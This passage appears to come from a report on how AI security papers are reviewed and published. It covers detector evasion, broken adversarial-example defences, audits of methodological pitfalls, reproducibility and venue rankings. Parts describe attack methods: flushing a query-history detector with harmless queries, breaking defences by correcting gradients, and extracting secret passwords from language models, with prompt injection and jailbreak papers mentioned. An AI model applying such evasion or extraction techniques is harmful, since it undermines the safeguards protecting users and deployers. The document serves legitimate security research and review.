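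Researchers tested Blacklight, a detector published at USENIX Security in 2022, which compares each query with recent ones and raises an alarm if two are too similar. On an adversarially trained model, it stopped 93 of 100 white-box attacks and 87 of 100 black-box attacks. It raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice recordings. Real users may be harder to tell from attackers, though, because people often submit several nearly identical photos of the same thing.

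The detector stored only the last 50 queries. Attackers who knew about it could send enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones to push the earlier ones out of storage, and then succeeded almost every time. Eykholt and colleagues reply that this takes money and time, and that an attacker who misjudges how many queries the detector stores will set off the alarm. The extra expense and delay may be small, though, because the white-box attack took about seven rounds on average, so an attacker would need roughly 300 harmless queries to fill the gaps between rounds.

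Security engineers would see some value in a defence that only slows attackers down, as long as someone is watching for them. Nasr and colleagues are stricter. They want to know whether a defence works at all, so they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because these stop less skilled attackers. Much of the disagreement is about whether a paper should get credit for making an attack harder or only for making it impossible.

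Defences that combine several safeguards are hard to review. Rando and colleagues accept that companies have protected users with layers of safeguards, some of them secret, but object that outsiders can't test such systems rigorously. Authors who describe a company's monitoring in full may help attackers, but if they keep it secret, reviewers have to take their claims on trust.

### When reviewers find an attack too familiar

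Papers that contain only attacks can also meet resistance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen defences. One NeurIPS reviewer found its significance hard to judge, because others had already shown that such defences often fail, and considered the technical part "not novel" because the attacks used existing techniques. Tramèr and colleagues thought it was important that existing techniques were enough to break the defences, because this meant the defences' creators could have found the weaknesses themselves.

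Another reviewer asked whether the team could turn its attacks into an automated procedure that others could follow. That would have been a more conventional contribution to machine learning, but the paper's main message was that no automated procedure is enough.

A third reviewer, who claimed a long record in security, considered the paper important because it exposed the poor quality of published defences. This reviewer wanted the paper to describe the attacker precisely in each case, and warned that security researchers would not take it seriously otherwise. Calling an attack "white-box" was not enough, partly because the term means something different in security.

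These are much the same demands that the invented marketplace paper faced, with one reviewer looking for a new method and another for a threat model. This time, according to the meta-review, NeurIPS accepted the paper after several rounds of discussion, in which the reviewers came to agree that it was valuable though imperfect. Its authors included some of the best-known people in the field. A less experienced team might have had more trouble persuading the reviewers, even though NeurIPS hides authors' names from them.

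## Which errors get past reviewers who know only one of the fields?

IEEE S&P accepted one defence in 2023 and another in 2024 whose reported results were mathematically impossible. Researchers who audited other machine learning papers from security venues found at least one methodological problem in every paper. All of this work had passed peer review, but the reviewers' names and backgrounds are confidential, so any evidence that they knew only one of the fields is indirect.

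### An impossible result

The 2024 paper presented Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, examined its results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The Sabre paper reported that its model stayed more than 60% accurate when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

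No model can do this. If *x* is an image and *g* is a plain grey square with every pixel at 0.5, then

‖*x* − *g*‖∞ ≤ 0.5 for every image *x*,

because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The attacker can therefore turn every digit into the same grey square. The model has no way to tell which digit the square used to be, so with ten digits to choose from it will be right about 10% of the time at best.

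The Sabre paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so a competent attack shouldn't make a model more accurate. Sabre's developers explained the higher accuracy by saying that Sabre removed noise from the images. Carlini replied that, if so, doing nothing would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

A reviewer could have caught both problems without running any code. The attack improved accuracy, which a reviewer could have recognized as a sign of error by briefly considering what an attacker can do. Recognizing the grey square problem requires some familiarity with attack budgets, but Carlini and his co-authors had already published that argument twice.

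Sabre's results pointed to gradient masking, and the cause was one line of the test code. That line calculated the gradient as if the defence's cleaning step left each image unchanged. This shortcut works for attacking some defences, but the attack on Sabre needed the true gradient. When Carlini removed the shortcut, accuracy under attack fell to 0%, as he reported in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

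The authors told Carlini that their first release of the code was incomplete, and published a new version with a rounding step that their paper hadn't described. Rounding gives an attacker no usable gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. This time the attack needed the shortcut, which the authors' test lacked. Carlini added it and broke the defence again. A third version changed about 300 lines, and he broke it by disabling a single line.

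According to Carlini, the authors said they left the rounding step out of the paper for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to their method. He objected that if the defence failed without the step, the paper should have described it. He emailed them six times in six weeks and asked the program chairs for help before he published his criticism, two weeks before the conference. The third version arrived about three weeks after that. This is only Carlini's account of the correspondence, but anyone can check the arithmetic and repeat his changes to the code.

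The defence that IEEE S&P accepted in 2023 had a similar problem. The paper reported that an attacker who could change each pixel by 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so changing each pixel by up to 1 is enough to turn any image into any other. The paper also claimed that an attacker would fail even after overwriting the central 90% of the image, which contains almost all of most MNIST digits.

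Carlini thought the reviewers of these papers either couldn't do the work correctly or were too overworked to do it, and he had no way to tell which. He had broken more than 30 published defences, and said he had never seen anything as obviously wrong as the 2023 result. This may mean that such basic mistakes are rarer at ML venues, where many of those defences appeared. But he didn't treat ML venues as a model. He excluded ML conferences ("too many of those") from his offer to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence at a leading security conference before he did.

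Attack papers can contain bugs too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack that was supposed to change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 steps, but its code allowed changes of up to 160. When the attack stayed within the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness.

### Ten pitfalls in machine learning for security

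In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for recurring problems by checking 30 papers from ten years of the four security venues for ten pitfalls. Most of the papers applied ML to security, for example to detect malware or network intrusions, so the audit is about the field closest to AI security.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
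| Sampling bias | The data don't represent what the system will meet in use |
| Label inaccuracy | Some examples marked harmless are malicious, or the reverse |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, such as next year's malware |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut that has nothing to do with the task |
| Biased parameter selection | The researchers tune the system on the data they use to test it |
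| Inappropriate baseline | They don't compare it with simpler or existing methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | They choose a score that hides failures that matter in use |
| Base-rate fallacy | They overlook how rare attacks are when they interpret the score |
| Lab-only evaluation | They test only in the laboratory and don't discuss the practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | They ignore attacks on the model itself |

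Two researchers from a pool of six reviewed each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. All six had published on machine learning and security at one of the four venues. They gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Even before discussing the papers, they agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of them at least partly, and data snooping 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, a lab-only evaluation or an inappropriate performance measure. Authors discussed the problem in only 22% of cases.

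These percentages describe 30 papers that Arp and colleagues chose as representative examples, and a random sample might give different percentages. A pitfall doesn't make a paper's conclusion false. Arp and colleagues considered all 30 papers excellent contributions, and accepted that researchers often can't eliminate sampling bias. One reason, according to Biggio (2024) in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, is that attackers keep changing their methods to avoid detection, so data on their behaviour quickly go out of date.

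### How a 99% accurate detector fails

To illustrate the base-rate fallacy, suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Its designers test it on a million events, half of them malicious. A company then installs it on a network where one event in 10,000 is malicious.

| | Designers' test | Company network |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
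| Malicious events | 500,000 | 100 |
| Attacks caught | 495,000 | 99 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 1% |

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If *b* is the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

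The detector behaves the same way in both settings, with the same accuracy, but on the company's network only about 100 of every 10,098 alarms are worth investigating. If the network produces a million events a day and each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 105 people working eight-hour days to check them all. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the same network.

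The designers would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. Biggio makes the general point that malicious events are often so rare that even an extremely low false-positive rate is unacceptable.

Arp and colleagues marked this fallacy, a mistake in interpreting a result, as present in only 10% of the papers. They counted the choice of an unsuitable score separately.

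### A detector that recognised the shop

Other pitfalls are harder to see from the paper alone, as Arp and colleagues showed with Android apps. In a large public collection that researchers often use, about 80% of all apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged as malicious by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who collects harmless and malicious apps without checking their source will end up with two groups that differ in origin as well as behaviour.

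To measure the effect, they combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese stores. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, caught 96.4% of the malware from the Chinese stores and 84.6% of the malware from Google Play, the same store as the harmless apps.

The detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. One of the five features that best identified a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, a sign that the detector was partly recognising which app store an app came from.

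A reviewer would need to know both fields to suspect this. An ML reviewer would know that models take shortcuts, but might not know that Chinese app stores are the source of much of the available malware. A security reviewer might know where the malware came from without realising that a model could use its origin as a shortcut.

In another test, Arp and colleagues examined a dataset for training models to find vulnerable code. Buffers (memory a program sets aside for data) of certain sizes appeared only in the vulnerable examples or only in the safe ones. A neural network designed for the task relied on clues like this, and a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. Comparing the network with a simple method before publication would have raised doubts about what the network had learned.

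They also asked 135 people who had worked on the 30 papers for their views. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the papers, and all of them accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall. Of those who replied, 92% thought lab-only evaluations were common in security research, and 77% thought the base-rate fallacy was common. No one replied from the other 17 papers, whose authors may have disagreed more.

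### Nine pitfalls with language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar audit of research on large language models. It covers all 72 papers they could find from 2023 and 2024 at the four security venues and four software engineering conferences. Roughly half were about the security of language models, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities.

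Fifteen researchers took part, with two assigned to each paper. Their agreement was moderate, with an average κ of 0.55, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The figures below include papers in which they judged a pitfall likely but had no direct evidence of it.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact version of the model | 62 | 0 |
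| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors test some models and draw conclusions about others | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model sees only part of it | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | One fixed or vague wording of the instructions skews the results | 23 | 5 |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
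| Data poisoning | The authors train on web data without checking for tampering | 20 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks its answers | 15 | 9 |
| Model collapse | The authors train a model on other models' output | 10 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the cases. The share rises to about a fifth without model ambiguity, which accounts for about a quarter of all cases and which no paper discussed. Papers about the security of language models did no worse than the others. On average, about 20% of the nine pitfalls were clearly present in them, compared with 24% in papers on finding vulnerabilities and 28% in papers on repairing them.

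Evertz and colleagues then ran four case studies to see how much these problems could matter.

**Model ambiguity and the surrogate fallacy.** A paper on detecting hateful posts identified its model only as GPT-4. When the experiment was repeated, one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%. OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 caught 62%.

They also told models to keep a password secret and tried 1,000 times to extract it. The attacks worked 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. People often run free models in compressed versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In one distribution of CodeLlama, a small model, attacks succeeded 19% of the time on the full version and 63% on a lightly compressed one. A second distribution showed no such jump at that level of compression, so a reader would need to know exactly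 which file the researchers used.

Researchers tested the effect of **data leakage** by deliberately including some test examples in the training data of a model that finds vulnerable code. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of vulnerabilities found, by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose almost in proportion to the amount of test data leaked.

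They then tested seven existing models for leakage. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 code functions and 100 programmers' notes from a public dataset, and asked it for the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This makes leakage of that dataset unlikely. It is also a reason for caution about the audit's count of 47 papers affected by leakage, since 27 of those were only "likely" cases.

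**Context truncation.** Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and can take in only a limited number at once. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets were longer than 512 tokens, and eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities had used at least one model with a limit of 512 or less. In one real vulnerability, the faulty line comes after the 512th token, so such a model would have to judge the function without seeing the fault.

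**Model collapse.** Evertz and colleagues trained a small model on 50,000 samples of code, had it write new code, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for ten generations. The output became steadily less like what the first model would write. This is an extreme test, because each new generation was trained only on the previous one's output. They present all four studies as illustrations and don't claim that the effects would be the same size elsewhere.

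### Code that doesn't run

Reviewers could in principle catch some of these errors by running a paper's code. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried this on a large scale in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*. They collected 744 papers that used machine learning from the four security venues between 2013 and 2022, and found code for 298 (40%).

They allowed up to an hour to get each program working and up to ten hours to train a model. About 56% of the programs didn't run. Others ran but lacked something needed for a comparison, such as data or useful output. For example, one paper claimed a performance gain, but its program printed only "DONE!". Another 4% ran but gave different results. Only 20% gave results within 5% of the published ones, which is about 60 papers, or 8% of the original 744.

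Many of the failures had ordinary causes, such as missing files or software that had changed since the authors wrote their code. Olszewski and colleagues could probably have fixed some of them with more than an hour. A program that doesn't run in 2023 may have worked for its authors in 2015.

More recent work may be easier to check. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, and could access the code or data for 57% of them. Chen tested the artifacts from 18 papers. Ten completed the procedure described in the paper, and one more did after Chen repaired the software environment. The sample is small, and Chen calls the results exploratory.

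Olszewski and colleagues point out that running code doesn't show that it is correct. For example, someone who ran Sabre's original test and got the published accuracy would have reproduced the bug along with the result. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) also notes that the checks conferences now offer establish that a program can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

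### Was missing expertise to blame?

None of these audits recorded who reviewed the papers. A committee that included an ML specialist might have accepted just as many flawed papers. To find out, researchers would need to know the reviewers' backgrounds, or at least compare the papers with similar ones at ML venues.

No audit seems to have applied the same checklists to security papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The closest equivalents are the re-evaluations of defences described earlier, which broke most of the defences they tested from papers at ML venues. Reviewers who knew machine learning had presumably approved those papers.

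For ML papers in general, Olszewski and colleagues cite a study by Raff, who replicated 62% of 255 papers from 1984 to 2017. Raff wrote his own code from the papers' descriptions, whereas Olszewski and colleagues ran the authors' code, so the gap between 62% and their 20% is weak evidence of a difference between the two fields.

Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes a challenge in which volunteers used AI coding agents to test claims from ICML papers in the summer of 2026. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that the volunteers examined 2,226 papers, verified at least one claim in 51% of them, and found at least one claim false or contested in 23%. An automated judge made these decisions, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a contested claim isn't necessarily wrong. Probably few of the papers were about security.

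ML researchers also make some of the mistakes on Arp's list, including the use of inappropriate baselines. Olszewski and colleagues mention a study of recommender systems in which simpler models beat 11 of the 12 systems that the researchers had managed to reproduce. Security reviewers are unlikely to have seen that work.

The pattern of errors at security venues doesn't clearly point to a lack of ML knowledge either. If that were the main problem, reviewers should have missed data snooping and badly tuned models but noticed unrealistic tests, which are a security researcher's concern. Yet more than half of the papers Arp and colleagues examined had a lab-only evaluation. A lack of ML knowledge better explains the high rate of inappropriate threat models, because a reviewer trained in network security might not think of attacks on the model itself.

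The auditors also had advantages unrelated to expertise, since they knew which problems to look for and could take their time. Olszewski and colleagues spent about eight person-years, or roughly three days per paper if spread evenly over all 744, assuming 260 working days a year. Any reviewer who read only the paper would have missed some errors, including the faulty line in Sabre's code and test data hidden in a company's training set.

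Even people who know both fields make these mistakes. DREBIN, whose lead author was Daniel Arp, was one of the 30 papers in the first audit, all of which had at least three pitfalls.

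## How do rankings, careers and deadlines steer the choice of venue?

On the conference list that many Chinese universities use, all four security venues and all three ML venues have the top grade. An author who follows that list can resubmit a rejected AI security paper to the other community without settling for a lower grade, so the choice may depend mainly on which deadline is next. Workshops and preprints earn much less credit, although some of the best-known research on attacking language models first appeared there.

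### How a venue becomes a grade

Hiring committees and funders often have to compare researchers whose work they can't judge themselves. They can use a venue list, which sorts conferences and journals into classes, and grade each paper by the class of its venue.

The China Computer Federation (CCF) sorts recommended conferences and journals into three classes in its *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录* (2022). Class A for security contains CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and two cryptography conferences. The CCF has since issued a seventh edition, which NeverGpDzy's *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)* (2026) reproduces. For machine learning, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a guide with deadlines up to October 2026, lists NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in class A.

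*Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings) ranks universities by the papers their faculty publish at selective conferences, so workshop papers and preprints don't improve a university's position. In July 2026 its security section listed CCS, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, and listed NDSS separately below them. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* marks NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as conferences that CSRankings counts.

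Academic committees grade conferences for the CORE list, which ICORE maintains. A* marks a flagship conference, A an excellent one and B a good or very good one. ICORE notes that papers at an A* conference aren't necessarily cited more than those at an A conference, so the top grade partly reflects standing within a field. The conference-tracking site MyHuiban lists both NDSS and ICML as A* (*NDSS 2026*; *ICML 2025*).

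The journal IRRJ (2026) wrote in a social-media post that Chinese universities often don't count publications at venues outside the CCF list. This is one journal's account and gives no figures, but several universities use the CCF classes in their own documents. A laboratory at Wuhan University adds the CCF class in brackets when it announces an accepted paper. The deadline calendar of a computing school at China University of Petroleum (2025) groups conferences by class, so authors see the class and the next deadline together. In Germany, ATHENE's *Conference Radar* does much the same with CORE ranks.

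Some universities adjust the CCF's grades. Beijing Jiaotong University's cybersecurity list, *北京交通大学“网络空间安全”一级学科推荐国际会议和期刊列表* (2025), gives an A+ to the CCF's class A venues in security, networks and computer architecture, but only an A to class A venues in every other field. A security researcher there would earn an A+ for a paper on prompt injection at NDSS and an A for the same paper at NeurIPS, even if the NeurIPS reviewers understood it better. How much that matters for a degree or a promotion depends on the university's other rules.

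Careers also came up when Soneji and colleagues interviewed security reviewers. Doupé quotes one of them, a former chair, on authors who game a partly random review process. If their jobs depend on getting papers accepted, the chair asked, "why would you blame them for doing something that works"?

### What happens when a ranking changes

NDSS received 694 submissions for its 2024 conference and 1,311 for 2025, an increase of 89%. Program co-chair Pöpper wrote in her commentary for NDSS that she could only speculate about the reasons. She suggested that Chinese rankings had upgraded NDSS to a top-tier venue that year, which seemed to have brought in many more papers from Chinese authors. The 2025 conference accepted 96 papers by authors from China and 97 by authors from the United States.

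The dates don't fit this explanation neatly. An older copy of the CCF list, *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术刊物 会议和期刊目录*, ranks NDSS in the second class, and the 2022 edition ranks it in the first. NDSS takes submissions in the year before each conference, so the 2022 edition should already have been in force when authors submitted the 694 papers for 2024. The effect may have been delayed, because research takes time and universities have to update their own rules.

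Pöpper may also have had a different ranking in mind. Tsinghua University's venue list, *TH CPL*, also puts NDSS in class A. Beijing Jiaotong gives an A to anything in Tsinghua's class A, so a change to Tsinghua's list can change how Beijing Jiaotong rates a paper.

Submissions were also rising elsewhere, but more slowly. IEEE S&P, which was already in class A on the older list, received 1,740 papers for 2025, according to the conference guide *中国计算机学会(CCF)推荐学术会议-A(网络与信息安全)*, and 1,995 for 2026, an increase of 15%. The NDSS figures cover different years, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something particular to NDSS added to the general growth. The upgrade is a plausible cause, but testing this would require several years of NDSS submissions broken down by country.

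A change in the opposite direction has had no obvious effect so far. The CCF downgraded IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, which Shanghai Jiao Tong's guide now lists in class B. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an August 2026 article on a Chinese technology news site, reported that the downgrade didn't reduce submissions from Chinese researchers. But if it came with the seventh edition, which is dated March, most authors had already submitted by IJCAI's January 19 deadline, and the 2027 figures will be a better test.

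The CCF can also threaten to remove a conference from its list. In March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that ruled out submissions from institutions under certain US sanctions. On March 25, six weeks before the paper deadline, the CCF called on Chinese researchers to boycott the conference and warned that it would drop NeurIPS from the list unless the organisers changed the rule. NeurIPS apologised two days later, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and revised the text, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

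On the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology said it wouldn't accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its own evaluations. UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reported that it softened this within days. NeurIPS papers up to 2025 would count as before, authors could apply to have 2026 papers recognized, and other institutions could make their own rules. Shanghai Jiao Tong's guide still lists NeurIPS in class A. But for part of that spring, a Chinese author finishing an AI security paper couldn't be sure how a NeurIPS acceptance would count by the time it came, and could avoid that risk by choosing a security venue.

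Travel may also influence the choice of venue. Leiphone reported that visa problems kept Chinese researchers away from IJCAI, and ACM CCS requires at least one author of each accepted paper to present it in person. NDSS and IEEE S&P scheduled their 2026 meetings in California, and Osaka University's deadline calendar, *International Conference*, lists USENIX Security 2027 in Denver. An author who doubts they can get a US visa has a reason to submit elsewhere, even if these venues rank highly.

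### The odds of trying again

Suppose every submission has the same probability *p* of acceptance, and each decision is independent of the others. The probability of at least one acceptance in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At NDSS's 2025 acceptance rate of 16.1%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% |
| 2 | 29.6% |
| 3 | 40.9% |
| 4 | 50.4% |

Submitting a paper three times raises its chance of acceptance to about 41%, even if the authors never improve it. This makes persistence attractive, but the figure is probably too high for most papers. The decisions aren't independent, because a rejection is evidence that a paper is weak.

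For example, suppose a fifth of all papers are strong and have a 50% chance of acceptance at each attempt, while the rest have a chance of about 7.6%. The average on the first attempt is still 16.1%. But a smaller share of the rejected papers are strong, so the average chance on the second attempt falls to 12.7%. Over three attempts, 34% of the papers get in, compared with 41% if every paper had a 16.1% chance each time.

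In NeurIPS's 2021 experiment with two committees, the acceptance rate was about 23% for all papers but 14.9% for papers the other committee rejected.

A rejected paper may have a better chance at the next venue if its authors use the reviews to fix real problems. Its chances may also fall, because the leading security conferences share many of their reviewers, and someone who disliked the paper at CCS may see it again at NDSS. Results also lose novelty while the authors wait, especially in a subject where another team may be testing the same model.

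### A year of deadlines

Authors can submit a paper to only one conference at a time, and ACM CCS doesn't let them withdraw a full paper before the final decision. In the first 2026 cycle, authors who saw hostile reviews during the March rebuttal therefore had to wait until April 9 to submit elsewhere. Those whose papers CCS rejected early, on February 20, could do so seven weeks sooner.

With a paper ready in January 2026, an author could get three decisions within the year by moving between the communities:

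| Conference | Deadline | Decision | Time until the next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM CCS, first cycle | January 14 | April 9 | 27 days |
| NeurIPS | May 6 | September 24 | 1 day |
| ICLR | September 25 | December 16 | – |

The whole sequence takes 336 days. NeurIPS authors had their reviews from July 22, so they could start revising long before the decision. Those who waited for the decision had one day, which was only enough time to change the format.

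CCS had a second deadline on April 29, 2026, a week before the NeurIPS deadline, but it did not accept papers that it had reviewed and rejected in the first cycle. All four security venues have some form of this ban, which may persuade some authors to spend longer on a rejected paper. An author in a hurry can avoid the ban by submitting to another conference, which for an AI security paper that April could mean moving from a security venue to a machine learning one.

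Twenty-seven days is enough time to cut the hypothetical marketplace paper to nine pages and add standard benchmarks, but not to arrange a test on the marketplace's real filter.

Authors who can quickly reframe their work for the next deadline therefore have an advantage, though they can always wait for a later one. An attack that runs on any model is easy to extend with another model or benchmark, while a study of one deployed system is slow to change and hard to present as something else. This is an inference from the deadline calendar, and direct evidence would require comparing successive versions of rejected papers.

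Waiting to submit can leave a paper about a commercial language model out of date. An experiment from January 2026 will be eleven months old when ICLR makes its decision in December, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Doctoral students whose funding is about to end have another reason not to skip a deadline.

### Limits on how many papers an author can submit

Senior researchers can also improve their odds by putting their names on many papers. At USENIX Security 2025, six people were co-authors on at least 20 submissions each, including one with 36 and another with 39. Doupé quotes the program chairs, who found it hard not to question how much such authors had contributed to each paper. At the 17% acceptance rate Doupé uses for USENIX Security, someone with 39 submissions could expect six or seven acceptances.

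Security venues now limit this by capping each author at six or seven papers per cycle. By the formula above, though, someone with six papers at NDSS would still have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance, while a doctoral student with a single paper would have 16%. Unlucky reviewer assignments barely affect the head of a large laboratory but may delay the student by a year.

IEEE S&P's 2016 rules placed extra requirements on anyone who submitted more than three papers, not counting SoK papers. If another venue had already considered one of these papers, the authors had to attach the complete reviews and explain what they had changed since. In 2017, these authors also had to begin all their titles with "BULK SUBMISSION:". These rules let reviewers see whether the authors had dealt with earlier criticism, which a simple cap does not.

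Doupé is sceptical of submission caps because of what authors may do to stay under them. A laboratory head with one paper too many can hold it back until the next deadline, which at CCS in 2026 would have meant a 15-week wait. The head can instead take their own name off the paper. The conference then has no record of the head's conflicts of interest, so a close colleague of theirs could end up reviewing it. The publication also doesn't create the conflicts of interest that co-authorship normally would for future reviewing, and on the student's CV it looks like work done without an adviser.

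At CCS, the adviser couldn't correct this later, because CCS doesn't allow new authors after the submission deadline. Doupé would prefer a statement of what each author contributed, and raises the possibility of investigating doubtful authorship after publication. Caps could also move papers between the communities. ICLR's cap is much higher, so a large group that has reached the cap at a security venue could send its remaining AI security papers to ICLR.

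### Influence without a leading venue

Authors who don't want to wait can post a preprint. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues posted a paper on indirect prompt injection, an attack that reaches a model through outside material such as web pages. They published it that November as *Not What You've Signed Up For* at AISec, a workshop held with ACM CCS. CSRankings doesn't count the workshop, and the security section of the China Computer Federation's 2022 list doesn't include it.

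Prompt injection has since become an established subject. The 2026 ACM CCS call for papers lists it among the attacks that authors might study, alongside older ones such as data poisoning. The chairs can also desk-reject a submission that tries to disrupt reviewing with prompt injection. Many people have worked on the problem, so its prominence doesn't measure one paper's influence, but the missing rank evidently didn't keep the idea out of the leading conferences.

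Andy Zou and colleagues posted *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in July 2023. The paper describes automated attacks on models trained to refuse harmful requests. Other researchers began testing its method and comparing their own attacks with it while the paper was still a preprint.

Neither history shows that a leading conference rejected the work. The authors may have wanted to release it quickly. A security venue takes around three months to reach a first decision, while anyone, including the developers of the systems it concerns, can read a preprint the day it appears.

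These are also two of the most famous papers in the subject, so they aren't typical of preprints. Less prominent authors may find the route harder. ICLR's 2026 rules excused authors from comparing their work with preprints, which made a new attack or defence easier to ignore if it had appeared only as a preprint. Where a university counts only listed venues, even a widely read preprint may not help a student's record.

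Preprints probably suit company researchers better than academics. CSRankings counts papers by university faculty, so a paper written entirely by a company's staff doesn't affect the rankings. A company also has less use for a CCF grade than a university does, and may care more about fixing a product or protecting an invention. ACM CCS warns authors that the official publication date affects the deadline for patent filings.

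A company may also have more to lose from a full paper at a security venue. Research by its own staff, like that of Evtimov and colleagues, can expose a weakness in its product. At CCS, the company's researchers would have to share their code, data and models or convince the reviewers they had a good reason not to, such as a licensing restriction. Academics who attack another organisation's product have fewer commercial reasons to withhold their findings. But they usually can't inspect the system's internals, and they need accepted papers before a contract or grant runs out.

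All this is inferred from incentives, and companies differ. Some recruit on the strength of publications at leading conferences, and researchers who may want to return to a university need a publication record that it will recognise. Many teams also span different kinds of institution. The 2023 paper on automated attacks came from researchers at a university, a non-profit organisation and companies. In such a team, the company researchers might be content with a preprint, while a doctoral student still needs a paper at a recognised conference.

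## Have dedicated conferences and tracks closed the gap?

AI security now has its own workshop, conference and journal, and ACM CCS has a separate committee for it. Papers on the subject can therefore reach more specialist reviewers, but nobody has published figures showing whether work that draws on both fields does better as a result.

### A workshop with specialist reviewers

The oldest of these venues is AISec, a one-day workshop held alongside ACM CCS. In October 2025 it met for the 18th time and published 24 papers. The call for papers covers both the security of ML and the use of ML for security, and that year's best paper was about detecting phishing emails.

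AISec reviews papers quickly. Submissions were due on July 3, 2025, and decisions came 38 days later, on August 10, compared with 85 days for the first CCS cycle of 2026. But AISec sent reviews and decisions on the same day, so authors couldn't correct a reviewer's misunderstanding before the decision. It also limited the main text to ten pages and didn't require reviewers to read appendices.

AISec's 2025 committee included Daniel Arp and Jonathan Evertz, who led the two audits of machine-learning papers at security venues. Anyone submitting a paper that year therefore had some chance of getting a reviewer who had spent months cataloguing mistakes that other reviewers miss.

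ACM publishes the papers AISec accepts, and conferences generally refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere, so authors who publish at AISec usually can't publish the same paper at a venue that counts for more. Some prominent researchers publish there anyway. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who co-wrote *Obfuscated Gradients*, published a defence against prompt injection at AISec with three colleagues. Outsiders can't tell whether they tried a leading conference first.

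### What researchers said at Dagstuhl

In July 2022, 24 researchers, five of whom worked for companies, met for a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The organisers wanted to bring together people from machine learning and information security. The seminar's report, *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues), contains no joint conclusion about the two communities, but its accounts of individual talks and working groups are informative.

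Four academics asked why companies seemed to care so little about the security of their models. They blamed research that made simplistic assumptions and tested attacks mostly on old benchmarks.

They also suggested why researchers avoid real systems. Getting a company's permission can take months of correspondence and a confidentiality agreement, while testing without permission can cause legal trouble. The company may also update the system before the experiment is finished. If the attack works, the company fixes the flaw, and nobody else can repeat the experiment or improve on it. The group thought such papers therefore attracted few citations, and listed four with fewer than 60 each. Four chosen examples can't establish a pattern, but these problems would discourage anyone writing the invented marketplace paper from testing the real filter.

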